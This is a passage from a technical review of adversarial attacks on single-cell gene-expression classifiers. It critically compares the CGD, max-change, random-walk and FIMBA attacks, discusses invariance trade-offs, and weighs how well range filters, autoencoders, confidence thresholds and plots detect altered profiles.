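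On the lymph-node data, CHETAH's signature had 793 genes (about 3% of the total) and scRF's had 4,506 (about 18%). The attacks erased the target cluster's pattern from a heat map of the most distinctive genes without changing the label. The CHETAH result may again depend on the block size. Halving the dataset's roughly 25,400 genes five times gives blocks of about 793, so the signature could be one unsplit block, although the match may be a coincidence.

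A signature also depends on the direction of the edit. Perc99 switches genes on, so it hardly disturbs the genes that B cells already express strongly. The genes it can't change without changing the label are mostly those that B cells should not express, or those that count towards another cell type. The 9 genes are therefore more likely to be genes that scType expects to be silent in a B cell than B-cell markers. Finding the genes whose activity supports the label would require a search with perc1, which switches genes off.

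A cell type's signature can include genes that don't define the cell type. The signature for CD14+ monocytes, a type of white blood cell, included ten genes for parts of the ribosome, eight of which differed significantly between cell types in an ordinary statistical test. One of the eight, RPS4Y1, is on the Y chromosome. Women's monocytes don't express it, so it can't be part of what defines a monocyte. PBMC3k comes from one donor, so a classifier trained on it could rely on such a gene.

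### Is a longer signature better?

Fievet and colleagues treat a long signature as a sign of robustness. They argue that such a classifier uses many genes and will therefore respond when most of a profile has changed. For single-gene attacks, they count fewer successes as better.

The two measures can give different results. The table compares three invented classifiers, each of which starts with a score of 10 and keeps the label while the score is above zero.

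| Classifier | Single-gene attacks | Signature length |
|---|---|---|
| Ten genes, each lowering the score by 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 4,000 genes, each lowering the score by 0.01 | 0 | 3,001 |
| Returns "B cell" for every input | 0 | 0 |

The classifier with 4,000 weak genes does best on both measures, which supports the authors' interpretation. But the classifier that ignores its input also resists every single-gene attack, and only its signature length of zero reveals the problem. The classifier with ten strong genes has a longer signature than the one that ignores its input *because* it is vulnerable to single-gene attacks.

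This last effect always occurs when edits can only lower the score. Any gene that changes the label by itself will also change it in combination with others, so it must be in the signature. The signature is therefore at least as long as the list of single-gene attacks. Edits that raise the score can compensate for a gene that changes the label by itself and keep it out of the signature, but they are unlikely to do so in every case.

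Fievet and colleagues found that, as expected, scType tended to look less robust on one measure where it looked more robust on the other. Signature length and the number of single-gene attacks had a Spearman correlation of 0.66, where 1 means two lists have exactly the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The calculation left out random modifications, which give different results each time.

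The correlation doesn't prove a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. It covers only scType and seems to combine results from different modification types. Stronger edits produced both longer signatures and more single-gene attacks, with decile+5 near the bottom on both counts and aberrant values near the top. That alone could create a positive correlation, even if cell types with long signatures were no easier to attack than the rest. Calculating the correlation separately for each modification type would settle this. scRF is a counterexample when classifiers are compared, with no successful single-gene attacks on PBMC3k and a signature of thousands of genes on the lymph-node data.

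The rule that longer signatures are better has a more serious weakness with aberrant values. These values produced the longest signatures overall, so by this rule they would give classifiers their best results. But when the neural network scMLP changes "B cell" to "monocyte" because one gene has a value of 40,000, the new label is no more correct than the old one. The change still counts toward a longer signature, because signature length depends only on whether the label changed.

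### Excessive invariance

In research on images, excessive invariance means that a label stays the same when it should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, treat it as a separate source of error from excessive sensitivity. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard datasets without changing the values inside the network.

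They trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss based on the probability of the correct label, which Fievet and colleagues also used for scMLP. If ten genes are enough to separate B cells from every other type in the training data, a network can reach a low loss with those ten, and learning the rest of the B cell's profile would reduce the loss only slightly.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use the term "invariance adversarial example" for cases of this failure where the altered input belongs to another valid class and lies within a perturbation budget *ε* of the original. Inputs that no person could label go into a "garbage class" and don't count. Without the budget, an attacker could just swap in any image that the classifier already gets wrong.

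Tramèr and colleagues explain the trade-off using *ε\**, the size of the smallest change that alters an input's true class. A classifier that ignores all changes up to a limit above *ε\** will miss some real changes of class. If the limit is below *ε\**, the classifier may still react to larger changes that are irrelevant. No single limit avoids both errors unless the distance measure always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. They also prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

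Gene expression has the same difficulty. Suppose two related T-cell types differ in ten genes, by 2 each on the log-normalised scale. The L2 distance between them is 2 × √10 ≈ 6.3. In a cell with 3,000 RNA molecules, losing the only molecule of a gene lowers that gene's value by 1.47. If this happens in 200 weakly expressed genes, the cell moves by an L2 distance of 1.47 × √200 ≈ 20.8. An L2 budget that covers this measurement noise is more than three times the distance between the two cell types, so a classifier that gives the same label to everything within that budget can't distinguish the two types.

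Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the difference between the two to alter the original. Changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the altered images, which gave an independent measure of the true class. When the attack minimized the number of changed pixels, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images.

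The altered images fooled networks trained against PGD more often than undefended networks. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same new label as the evaluators for 33% of the successfully altered images, while a network trained on PGD examples with the same budget did so for none. The sample is small because the attack changed the evaluators' answers for only about a fifth of the images, but all the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported the same pattern earlier.

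Even a network with a mathematical guarantee often disagreed with the human evaluators. It was proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered within that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the true class.

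Training with larger budgets made the networks more vulnerable to these attacks, and even budgets below 0.1 had some effect. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Redrawing each cell's RNA counts during training might help in a similar way for expression profiles, because it teaches the network which changes are noise.

These results make it more plausible, but don't establish, that adversarial training could teach a gene-expression classifier to ignore real differences between cell types. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become strongly robust, and its digits are centred and cleaned in a way that may hide the problem during training. They also cite a contrary result, in which robust training made it harder to find two images of different classes with nearly the same values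 in a network's inner layers. One could test the idea directly by running a max-change attack on Sadria and colleagues' network before and after its adversarial training, using edits known to change the cell type.

### What an unchanged label proves

Fievet's tutorial considers a max-change attack a problem when a classifier keeps its label even though a large percentage of genes, sometimes as high as 99%, have been changed. That percentage can be misleading, because perc1 and perc99 leave many silent genes at zero. Since cells in PBMC3k have at most 2,500 detected genes, perc1 changes at most 18% of a cell's 13,700 values even when the search modifies every gene. A fairer report would count the values that actually changed and state by how much.

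A high percentage can also be normal. A classifier based on 50 good marker genes doesn't use 99.6% of PBMC3k's genes by design, and neither does a biologist who identifies cells from the same markers. The tutorial's example modifies 179 genes in a cluster of memory CD4 T cells without changing the label, but it leaves out the same well-known markers as the tutorial's single-gene attack. The result is therefore only weak evidence of whether the classifier would change the label if the cell type really changed.

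When perc99 changes many values, it produces a profile that no cell could have. In a cell with 3,000 molecules, raising 6,000 genes to at least the value of one molecule would bring the sum of the scaled counts to 20,000 or more, instead of the required 10,000. The profile would also contain the markers of B cells, T cells and platelets at once. Tramèr and colleagues would put it in the garbage class, so keeping the label "B cell" would not be an invariance error under their definition, though the classifier should withhold a label.

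Some classifiers, such as scMLP, can't return "unknown". With nine cell types to choose from, a random choice would match the original label about 11% of the time. Fievet and colleagues set CHETAH's confidence threshold to 0.01, so it is unlikely to stop before it reaches a specific type. scType can return "unknown", so its unchanged label for B cells is stronger evidence of a fault. The search counts a switch to "unknown" as a change of label, so a classifier that switches early will have a longer signature, which is better in this case.

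If a classifier labels each cell separately, a signature of zero under perc99 shows which cell type it assigns to one artificial profile. Once the attack has set every gene to its 99th percentile, all cells have the same profile, whichever cluster they came from, and therefore get the same label. CHETAH labels this profile "malignant" in the liver data, so malignant cells keep their label. Macrophages would also have been labelled "malignant", which would have counted as a changed label. At most one cell type in a dataset can have a signature of zero in this way.

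Decile+5 differs because the new value depends on the old one, so some of the original profile remains. A signature of zero may then mean only that the edit was weak, which could explain why scRF's label did not change for three of the four clusters in the table.

A more informative version of the attack would use real cells of another type. It could replace the RNA counts of a B cell with those of a T cell, one group of genes at a time, and normalise the result after each step. Once it has replaced every gene, the profile is that of a real T cell, so the correct final label is known. Only genes whose counts differ between the two cells would count as changed. If the classifier still returned "B cell" after the attack had replaced nearly all of these genes, including markers that the classifier doesn't use, that would be much stronger evidence of excessive invariance than a label that survives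 perc99.

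## Changing several genes by following the classifier's scores

An attack can use a classifier's scores to detect progress before the label changes. If switching on a gene lowers the score for "B cell" from 0.90 to 0.80, the classifier still labels the cell a B cell, but the attack can keep that edit and add another. Cluster-based gradient descent (CGD), the third main attack in adverSCarial, builds up its edits this way. FIMBA, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's attack, uses the classifier's outputs to identify the most important genes and takes their new values from real samples. Neither attack needs access to the classifier's internals.

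### One step of CGD

CGD estimates the gradient by finite differences: it changes a gene's value, runs the classifier again and measures how far the scores moved. Fievet and colleagues set the size of the change with two parameters. For a gene with value *x*, the test value is

*x*ₜₑₛₜ = *x* + *α*|*x*| + *ε*.

The multiplicative parameter *α* adds a share of the gene's current value, and the additive parameter *ε* adds a fixed amount. This *ε* is a step size for one gene, not a perturbation budget for the whole profile, and CGD has no such budget.

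The attack tries to close the gap between the cluster's current label and the second most likely cell type. It therefore calculates

slope = (change in the second type's score) − (change in the current label's score)

and gives the gene the new value

*x′* = *x* + sign(slope) · (*α*|*x*| + *ε*).

If the slope is positive, raising the gene's expression narrows the gap, so CGD raises it. If the slope is negative, CGD lowers the expression by the same amount, and if the slope is zero, CGD leaves it unchanged.

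Suppose *α* and *ε* are both 0.5, and a cell scores 0.60 for "memory CD4 T cell" and 0.30 for "naive CD4 T cell", a gap of 0.30.

| Gene | Value | Test value | Change in memory score | Change in naive score | Slope | New value | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.5 | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
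| D | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

After four tests and three edits, the classifier labels the cell "naive CD4 T cell". The row for gene B relies on the assumption, also used in CGD, that lowering the gene's expression has the opposite effect to raising it.

CGD tests one gene at a time across the whole cluster but calculates a slope for each cell, so it can raise a gene in some cells and lower it in others. It skips cells that already have the second type's label and stops when that type becomes the most common in the cluster. According to Fievet and Hergalant's manual, the user can also choose the new cell type or continue the attack after the label has changed.

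Computing the slope requires a score for every cell type. Fievet and colleagues ran CGD on four of their five classifiers and left out CHETAH, probably because it returns only the predicted type and one score. The scores also need to be graded. If every type scores either 0 or 1, the slope is zero unless a single edit changes a cell's label, so CGD is only a slow way to find single-gene attacks. Fievet's tutorial applies CGD to a marker-based classifier with such scores, using 24 memory CD4 T cells. The first 12 genes led to no edits, and editing the thirteenth, CCR7, made the classifier label all 24 cells as naive CD4 T cells.

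### Many small edits or a few large ones

Fievet and colleagues attacked the neural network scMLP with small steps and then with steps 20 times as large.

| Cluster | New label | Genes edited at *α* = *ε* = 0.5 | Genes edited at *α* = *ε* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells (blood) | natural killer cell | 151 | 3 |
| Smooth muscle cells (lymph node) | fibroblast | 2,121 | 43 |
| Mesenchymal cells (fetal kidney) | kidney epithelial cell | 1,109 | 55 |
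| Macrophages (liver) | monocyte | 1,806 | 65 |

The larger steps needed between 20 and 50 times fewer genes and cut the average running time from about three hours to seven minutes.

Fievet and colleagues conclude that the number and size of edits varied between classifiers, but that the sum of the modifications did not differ drastically. The table supports this for the network. If the edited genes were silent, each would change by 0.5 with small steps or 10 with large ones. The total change for the mesenchymal cells would then be about 555 with small steps and 550 with large ones, and for the smooth muscle cells it would be about 1,060 and 430. The L2 distances differ more because squaring gives large edits more weight. Measured this way, the attacks with large steps moved the profiles roughly three to four and a half times as far.

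The number of genes CGD has to edit differs drastically between classifiers. With *α* and *ε* at 1, it had to edit one gene to change scType's label on the kidney data and 577 to change scMLP's. CGD also needed far fewer edits for the SVM classifier scAnnotatR than for the scMLP network. At the 0.5 setting, it edited 10 to 28 genes for scAnnotatR and 151 to 2,121 for scMLP on the same four clusters. For the kidney epithelial cells, CGD could change scAnnotatR's label with 15 slight edits or 2 obvious ones.

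The edits are "slight" in how they look on a heat map, which is a poor guide to how much RNA they involve. Log-normalised values are logarithms, so multiplying one by 1.5 raises the underlying quantity to the power of 1.5. The table shows the effect of CGD raising a gene in a cell with 3,000 RNA molecules, assuming it edits log-normalised values.

| Molecules before the edit | *α* = *ε* = 0.5 | *α* = *ε* = 1 | *α* = *ε* = 10 |
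|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 6,600 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 15 | 67 billion |
| 50 | 1,070 | 22,900 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

At 0.5, an edit to a silent gene disappears when the count is rounded, while a gene with 50 molecules ends up with more than a third of the cell's original total. At 10, no edit is possible in any cell. A raised gene would have a value of at least 10, but even a gene that supplied all of a cell's RNA would have a value of only 9.21. Lowered genes also end at an impossible value, −1, when *α* = *ε* = 1. The three-gene attack on the CD8 T cells therefore resembles an attack with aberrant values more than a change a cell could make, and a range check would stop it.

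Fievet and colleagues log-normalised and scaled their data. If CGD edited z-scores instead, a step of 10 would move a gene by at least ten standard deviations, which would still put most genes far outside their normal range.

The tutorial's CCR7 edit is more believable because it changes raw counts. With *α* and *ε* at 1, a count of 0 becomes 1 and a count of 1 becomes 3, so the results are whole numbers of molecules. Each cell without CCR7 gains one molecule, which ordinary measurement noise could produce in one cell but is very unlikely to produce in all 24.

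CGD could attack all four classifiers with *ε* alone, but with *α* alone it failed on scMLP and the random forest scRF within 500 tested genes. The obvious reason is that *α* scales a gene's existing expression, so it can't switch on a silent gene, and most values in a single-cell profile are zeros. The package nevertheless defaults to *α* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0. Someone who runs CGD on a neural network with these defaults is likely to see it fail and could wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

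### Why small steps fail on trees

PGD has no usable gradient on a random forest. Finite differences can get around this, but only if the test crosses a threshold.

In a cell with 3,000 molecules, one molecule of a gene has a value of 1.47, and a tree that separates silent from active genes might place its threshold halfway, at 0.73. Testing a silent gene at 0.5 leaves it below the threshold, so the tree's vote doesn't change, the slope is zero, and CGD moves on. Testing it at 1 crosses the threshold. Real thresholds vary between trees, so a forest responds more gradually, but with 500 trees its scores can still change only in steps of 0.002. The same problem made XGBoost look robust when Rajhans and Khawarey attacked it with estimated gradients.

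CGD's formula also misses useful genes because it tests only an increase in expression. If a gene is already above every threshold, raising it has no effect, so the slope is zero even when lowering it would reverse many of the votes. This rules out many of the genes that the target cluster expresses strongly, which are often the ones that support its label. Something similar may have happened in the tutorial with the marker-based classifier. One of the 12 genes that CGD passed over was S100A4, which helps to tell memory from naive CD4 T cells. Raising it in memory cells could hardly change their label, and CGD didn't try lowering it. Testing both directions would fix this but would require more classifications.

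CGD had mixed results against scRF. With steps of 1, it changed scRF's label for a cluster of FCGR3A+ monocytes after testing 374 genes and editing 290 of them. But when Fievet and colleagues let the attack continue through 4,000 genes with steps of 10, scRF's ROC curves, which show how well its scores separate the cell types, changed only slightly.

The two findings come from different measures and possibly different clusters. A ROC curve depends on the order of the cells' scores, not on how high they are. If an attack lowers every B cell's score from 0.9 to 0.6 while all other cells stay below 0.5, the curve doesn't change. But a user who accepts only labels with a score above 0.8 would lose every B cell. Consistent with this, Fievet and colleagues found that F1 scores fell mainly when they required a high probability. The forest is harder to attack than the other classifiers, but the ROC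 curves make it look somewhat safer than it is.

### What the order of the genes hides

CGD stops as soon as the label changes, so it may never test most of the genes. Fievet and colleagues rank genes by differential expression and start with those whose activity differs most clearly between clusters. This saves time but biases the attack towards familiar markers. They acknowledge that the ranking is not ideal for finding less conspicuous genes, and suggest choosing genes at random or by how much their expression varies.

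The ranking also makes the comparison between classifiers uneven. These are the numbers for the FCGR3A+ monocytes with steps of 1.

| Classifier | Genes tested | Genes edited |
|---|---|---|
| scType | 18 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 23 | 9 |
| scRF | 374 | 290 |
| scMLP | 296 | 296 |

Fievet and colleagues explain the gap between the first two classifiers and the last two by how many genes each one uses. However, they had also chosen scAnnotatR's input genes from the top of the same ranking that CGD followed. CGD therefore began with the few genes that could affect scAnnotatR, as if it had been given the classifier's gene list. If it had tested genes in random order, it would have had to go through thousands of irrelevant ones to find them. The number of genes tested is a poor measure of how hard scAnnotatR would be to attack without that advantage.

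CGD probably edits more genes than necessary when attacking scMLP. It changes a gene by the full step whenever the slope isn't zero, whether the slope is 0.1 or 0.00001. Nearly every gene has some influence on a neural network, so many of the 296 edits may have contributed almost nothing. Fievet and colleagues propose a minimum slope for this reason. Until someone tests one, we know only that 151 to 2,121 edits were enough, not whether fewer would work.

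### Random search

An attack can also find combinations of genes without using scores. The random walk in adverSCarial, a faster alternative to its grid search, makes up to 100 random attempts by default to find a combination that changes the label, and up to 100 more to reduce the number of genes in it. At ten seconds per classification, 200 attempts take about 33 minutes.

Fievet's tutorial for this function, *advRandWalkMinChange*, attacks a cluster of 64 dendritic cells that CHETAH labels correctly whichever single gene the attack edits. The 17 candidate genes differ strongly between dendritic cells and CD14+ monocytes, and exclude the best-known markers. With three options per gene, as in the grid search, there are 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations. Within 15 steps, the walk found that switching off two genes, HLA-DQB1 and HLA-DPA1, changed the cluster's label to "UNDETERMINED".

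That is the shortest attack the walk found but not the most harmful. After a third edit, which switched on S100A8, CHETAH labelled 37 of the 64 cells as CD14+ monocytes. The walk kept the shorter attack because it compares attacks only by the number of genes changed. Labelling dendritic cells as monocytes is a definite mistake, whereas "UNDETERMINED" may be a sensible response to a profile with two important genes missing.

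The altered profile is biologically doubtful. HLA-DQB1 and HLA-DQA1 each code for one half of a protein that displays fragments of microbes to other immune cells. The attack switches off HLA-DQB1 throughout the cluster and leaves HLA-DQA1 active. Cells normally regulate the two genes together, so this combination would be unusual in one cell and very strange in all 64, although each value on its own is common in the dataset.

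### FIMBA: borrowing values from a misclassified sample

In FIMBA, a three-stage attack, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi avoid inventing values by finding a real sample that the classifier already gets wrong and making the target sample resemble it in the genes that matter most.

**Ranking the genes.** SHAP values measure how much each gene contributes to a prediction. Suppose a classifier's average score for "malignant" is 0.5 without the values of two genes, 0.7 with only gene A's, 0.6 with only gene B's and 0.9 with both. Gene A adds 0.2 when it is included first and 0.3 when it is included second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Gene B's is 0.15, and together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Thousands of genes have too many combinations to try, so software estimates the values from repeated predictions. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi found that a ranking based on ten samples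 worked about as well as a separate ranking for every sample.

**Finding the nearest error.** The attack searches the false positives and false negatives for the one closest to the target sample. It measures closeness with the Minkowski distance,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = (Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

which is the sum of the absolute differences when *p* = 1 and the L2 distance when *p* = 2.

For each selected gene, the attack computes ten evenly spaced values from the original sample's value to the misclassified sample's, and uses the one at "position *n* − 1", where *n* is ten. This is eight-ninths of the way if positions are counted from one, or the misclassified sample's own value if they are counted from zero. Either way, the attack moves the selected genes all or nearly all of the way to the misclassified sample's values and leaves the other genes unchanged.

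The attack needs the classifier's predictions and a labelled dataset, because identifying misclassified samples requires their true labels. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also tried correctly classified samples of the opposite class as targets, which worked particularly well on XGBoost. That version is easier to carry out, but its results are harder to interpret because the true label may change too.

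### How many genes FIMBA has to edit

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi tested two yes-or-no tasks.

| | Cancer | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 18,673 tissue samples | 50,000 lung cells |
| Genes | 2,881 | 2,000 |
| Question | Is the sample malignant? | Did the cell's donor have COVID-19? |
| Positive profiles | 10,506 | 34,233 |

They trained five models on each: a random forest, XGBoost and three neural networks designed for images (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer). For the image networks, they arranged each list of genes into a rectangle, treating the expression values as pixels.

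The curves of accuracy against the number of edited genes began to fall early and dropped sharply after about 400 genes, which is 14% of the genes in the cancer data and 20% in the COVID-19 data. The neural networks' accuracy kept falling as the attack edited more genes. For the two tree-based models, the decline levelled off at 500–600 genes on the cancer data and at 800–1,250 on the COVID-19 data, perhaps because the attack had already edited most of the genes that the trees used.

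Changing any single gene did little harm, in contrast to the 185 single-gene attacks on scType. *GenoArmory* describes FIMBA as modifying as few features as possible, but the attack still modifies hundreds. Unlike the random walk, it also has no step that removes unnecessary edits.

The right-hand end of each curve is weak evidence about robustness, because by then the attack has edited every gene and the altered profile is a copy or near-copy of a sample the classifier was already known to misclassify. The number of genes needed to lower accuracy before that point is more informative. A useful baseline would move the same number of randomly chosen genes towards the same sample. If accuracy fell just as fast with random genes, the SHAP ranking would add nothing.

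Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's random baseline differs in both respects, since it picks genes at random and gives them random values from −1 to 1, the full range of the scaled data. It severely degraded performance, including that of the tree-based models. On the COVID-19 data, false positives and false negatives tended to move in opposite directions. This would happen if the altered cells became so unusual that a model gave nearly all of them the same label. Like adverSCarial's random modification, this baseline would switch on most of the silent genes it edits.

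They also ran existing attacks on the same models. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, could change every gene by up to a quarter of that gene's range. It reduced the networks' accuracy to between 0.1% and 12.1% on the cancer data and between 0.1% and 32.3% on the COVID-19 data. Two black-box attacks reduced accuracy much less. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients by finite differences as CGD does, left accuracy above 97% for all five models on the cancer data and above 78% on the COVID-19 data. A pixel attack, which changes only a few values, left accuracy above 90% in every case.

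ZOO would be expected to fail on the forest and XGBoost because it relies on small finite differences, and small input changes often leave a tree's output unchanged. But the networks on the cancer data resisted ZOO just as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi altered some of the attacks to make them faster, which may have weakened them.

### Half of one sample and half of another

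Each value that FIMBA copies in full comes from a real measurement. This is an improvement on CGD, which calculates its values with a formula, but a profile that combines real values can still be impossible.

Copying a value from one cell to another can break the whole-molecule rule, as percentile edits can. FIMBA's edits are more believable in tissue samples than in single cells because intermediate values are normal in tissue.

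Correlation between genes is a problem for both. Suppose two genes always rise and fall together, with values of 1 and 1 in the original sample and 3 and 3 in the misclassified one. If SHAP ranks the first gene high and the second low, FIMBA produces 3 and 1, which matches neither sample nor anything in between. SHAP will give this kind of ranking when the model has learned to use only one of two redundant genes. The mismatch is smallest when the attack has changed very few genes or nearly all of them, and usually largest in between, where most of the interesting results are.

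Choosing the nearest misclassified sample limits the damage, since similar samples are safer to mix. But accurate models misclassify few samples, so there are few to choose from. The ResNet and the vision transformer still had 99.5% accuracy on the cancer data after the ZOO attack. If their accuracy was about the same without an attack, each made roughly 31 errors on about 6,160 test samples. TCGA alone covers 33 types of cancer, so the nearest misclassified sample to a lung tumour could easily be a tumour from another organ. Reporting the distance to the chosen sample alongside the typical distance between two samples of the same cancer would show how often this happens.

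Moving correlated genes as a group would be a simple improvement. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used a related method based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a profile into 500 numbers and reconstructs it. They interpolate between the compressed versions of two samples and decode the result, so all the genes shift together in patterns learned from real data. They wanted to produce poisoned training data quickly, and the network generated 1,000 profiles in about 45 seconds. The error was larger on the cancer data than on the COVID-19 data. The mean squared errors were 0.205 and 0.047, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.45 and 0.22 per gene on a scale from −1 to 1.

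### Choosing between the attacks

| | CGD | FIMBA | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | scores for every cell type | predictions, preferably as scores | labels only |
| Other data needed | cluster labels, used to rank the genes | a dataset with true labels and known errors | a list of candidate genes |
| Cost | at least one classification of the cluster per gene tested; minutes to hours on scMLP | many predictions for about ten samples, then a nearest-neighbour search | up to about 200 classifications by default |
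| Source of new values | a formula | a real misclassified sample | percentiles of the dataset, or the user's own rule |
| Main obstacle to plausibility | negative values, fractions of a molecule and, with large steps, impossibly high values | mixtures of two samples that break correlations | identical values in every cell of the cluster |

Their success rates can't be compared directly because no study has run all three on the same classifier and dataset. Fievet and colleagues count the genes needed to change a cluster's label, while Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi measure accuracy over individual samples on two-class tasks. The most informative comparison would allow each attack the same number of edits and convert every altered profile back to whole-number molecule counts before the final classification.

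## What detectors and defences catch and what they miss

A detector examines an expression profile and flags it if it looks altered. A defence, such as adversarial training, changes the classifier to make it harder to fool. The coverage of either is the range of attacks it has stopped in tests. If a detector has flagged every PGD profile in a test, it covers PGD, but its coverage of single-gene and max-change edits is still unknown.

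None of the main studies of attacks on expression profiles trained a detector on PGD profiles and then tested it on single-gene or max-change edits. Sadria and colleagues retrained a classifier but built no detector. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi compared altered datasets with the originals, and Fievet and colleagues judged from plots how visible their edits were.

The grid below combines their measurements with inferences from how each check works. M marks a measurement, I marks an inference, and a question mark means neither gives a clear answer.

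| Check | PGD | One gene, normal value | One gene, aberrant value | Max-change with perc99 | FIMBA | Removal of other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range filter | catches negative values (I) | misses (I) | catches (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (M) |
| Average reconstruction error | catches large budgets (I) | misses (I) | catches (I) | catches (I) | ? | misses (M) |
| Confidence threshold | often misses (I) | ? | misses on neural networks (I) | ? | ? | unreliable (M) |
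| Heat map | ? | sometimes visible (M) | visible if the gene is shown (I) | visible (M) | ? | misses (I) |
| UMAP plot | misses moderate budgets (M, for FGSM) | misses (M) | ? | misses (M) | ? | misses (I) |
| Detector trained on PGD | catches (I) | ? | ? | ? | ? | misses (M) |
| Repeated annotation on subsets of cells | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | catches some (I) |

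The last column refers to CohortHijack by Vashagh and Vashagh, who confirmed that the attack did not change the target's profile. A check of that profile alone must therefore give the same result before and after the attack.

### Range filters and counts

A range filter compares each value with the lowest and highest values in the training data, so it always stops aberrant values. Percentile edits pass because the new value comes from the dataset, and FIMBA's values pass because they lie between those of two real samples. A max-change attack with perc99 also passes, since each value is normal for its gene and the filter checks each gene separately.

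PGD usually fails a range filter because it lowers the values of some silent genes below zero. An attacker can easily avoid this by resetting negative values to zero after each step. The profile would still contain fractions of a molecule. A defender with the unscaled values and the cell's original total could find these by converting the values back to counts.

Quality control already counts the detected genes in each cell, but it does so before normalisation, and many of these attacks edit the matrix afterwards. Repeating the count just before classification would take almost no computation. If a max-change attack switches on 6,000 genes, every cell in the cluster exceeds the PBMC3k limit of 2,500 detected genes, and if it switches off nearly all genes, the cells fall below the minimum of 200. A single-gene edit changes the count by at most one, so this check would usually miss it.

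Percentile edits write the same value into every cell of the cluster, so a defender could look for genes with an identical nonzero value in all the cells. This would catch perc99 whether it edits one gene or thousands. It would miss most perc1 edits, which leave a row of zeros like that of any silent gene. An attacker could also evade it by copying a different real value into each cell. The check is therefore specific to how adverSCarial writes its edits, and it doesn't reduce a classifier's dependence on one gene.

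### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on real cells should reconstruct a real profile well and an altered one badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the profile was altered.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's autoencoder, which they didn't use as a detector, had a mean squared error of 0.047 on the COVID-19 data (2,000 genes, scaled from −1 to 1). For comparison, the table shows how much different edits would add to this error on average if the autoencoder rebuilt none of the change.

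| Edit | Added to the mean squared error | Increase over 0.047 | Change in the most affected gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gene moved across its entire range | 0.002 | 4% | 2 |
| Every gene moved by 0.1 | 0.010 | 21% | 0.1 |
| Every gene moved by 0.5, the limit for Auto-PGD | 0.250 | 532% | 0.5 |
| Half the genes moved by 1 | 0.500 | 1,064% | 1 |

A detector that averages the error over all genes is much more sensitive to PGD, which moves every gene by 0.1, than to a single-gene edit. Using the largest error in any gene instead makes the single-gene edit easy to detect, because the typical error is only about 0.22. But it also makes PGD hard to detect, so a defender would need both rules.

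The largest-error rule would cause many false alarms in single-cell data. If no cell in a dataset has more than one molecule of a given gene, one stray molecule can change that gene's value by most or all of its range.

Comparing genes that normally rise and fall together is a more specific check. It should flag the random-walk attack that switched off HLA-DQB1 but not its partner HLA-DQA1. But it can only work for genes with a close partner. It would help less against a max-change attack that switches on both partners, although the average error should be high in that case.

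False alarms limit all of these checks. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cells, 10 of them altered, and a detector catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the real cells. It raises about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. The falsely flagged cells will often belong to rare types, since the detector flags unusual profiles. Karin and colleagues used low typicality scores to find rare cells, so deleting every flagged cell could remove some of the most interesting biology in the dataset.

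### Confidence thresholds

A classifier that withholds uncertain labels has some protection against attacks that stop early. CGD stops once the new type is the most common in the cluster, so many of the cells are probably just past the decision boundary. If a cell ends with a probability of 0.46 for the new type and 0.44 for the old one, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the label.

PGD normally keeps raising the loss until it has used all its iterations, so it often ends with a confident wrong label. Aberrant values can also make a neural network confident in a wrong label. If one gene adds 40 to the network's sum for "monocyte" and nothing to its sums for other cell types, the final layer gives "monocyte" a probability of almost one.

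*GenoArmory* also lists detectors that add a little noise to an input and flag the input if the loss rises steeply. These would probably miss aberrant values too, because the noise barely changes the output when one gene outweighs all the rest.

Whether a confidence threshold would catch a max-change attack depends on the classifier's score, which the search ignores. The score for "B cell" might drop from 0.95 to 0.35 and still be the highest, but a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the label. adverSCarial requires classifiers to return a score with each label, so the search could record the final score without extra classifications. Reporting that score with the signature would distinguish classifiers that remain confident from those that keep the label only because no other type scores higher.

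### Heat maps and UMAP plots

Fievet and colleagues examined how visible their edits were on heat maps and UMAP plots. On a heat map, each row is a gene, each column is a cell and colour shows the expression level.

Single-gene edits to the liver data were sometimes visible in the edited gene's row, but they preserved the cell type's overall pattern, whereas the max-change attacks on the lymph-node data did not.

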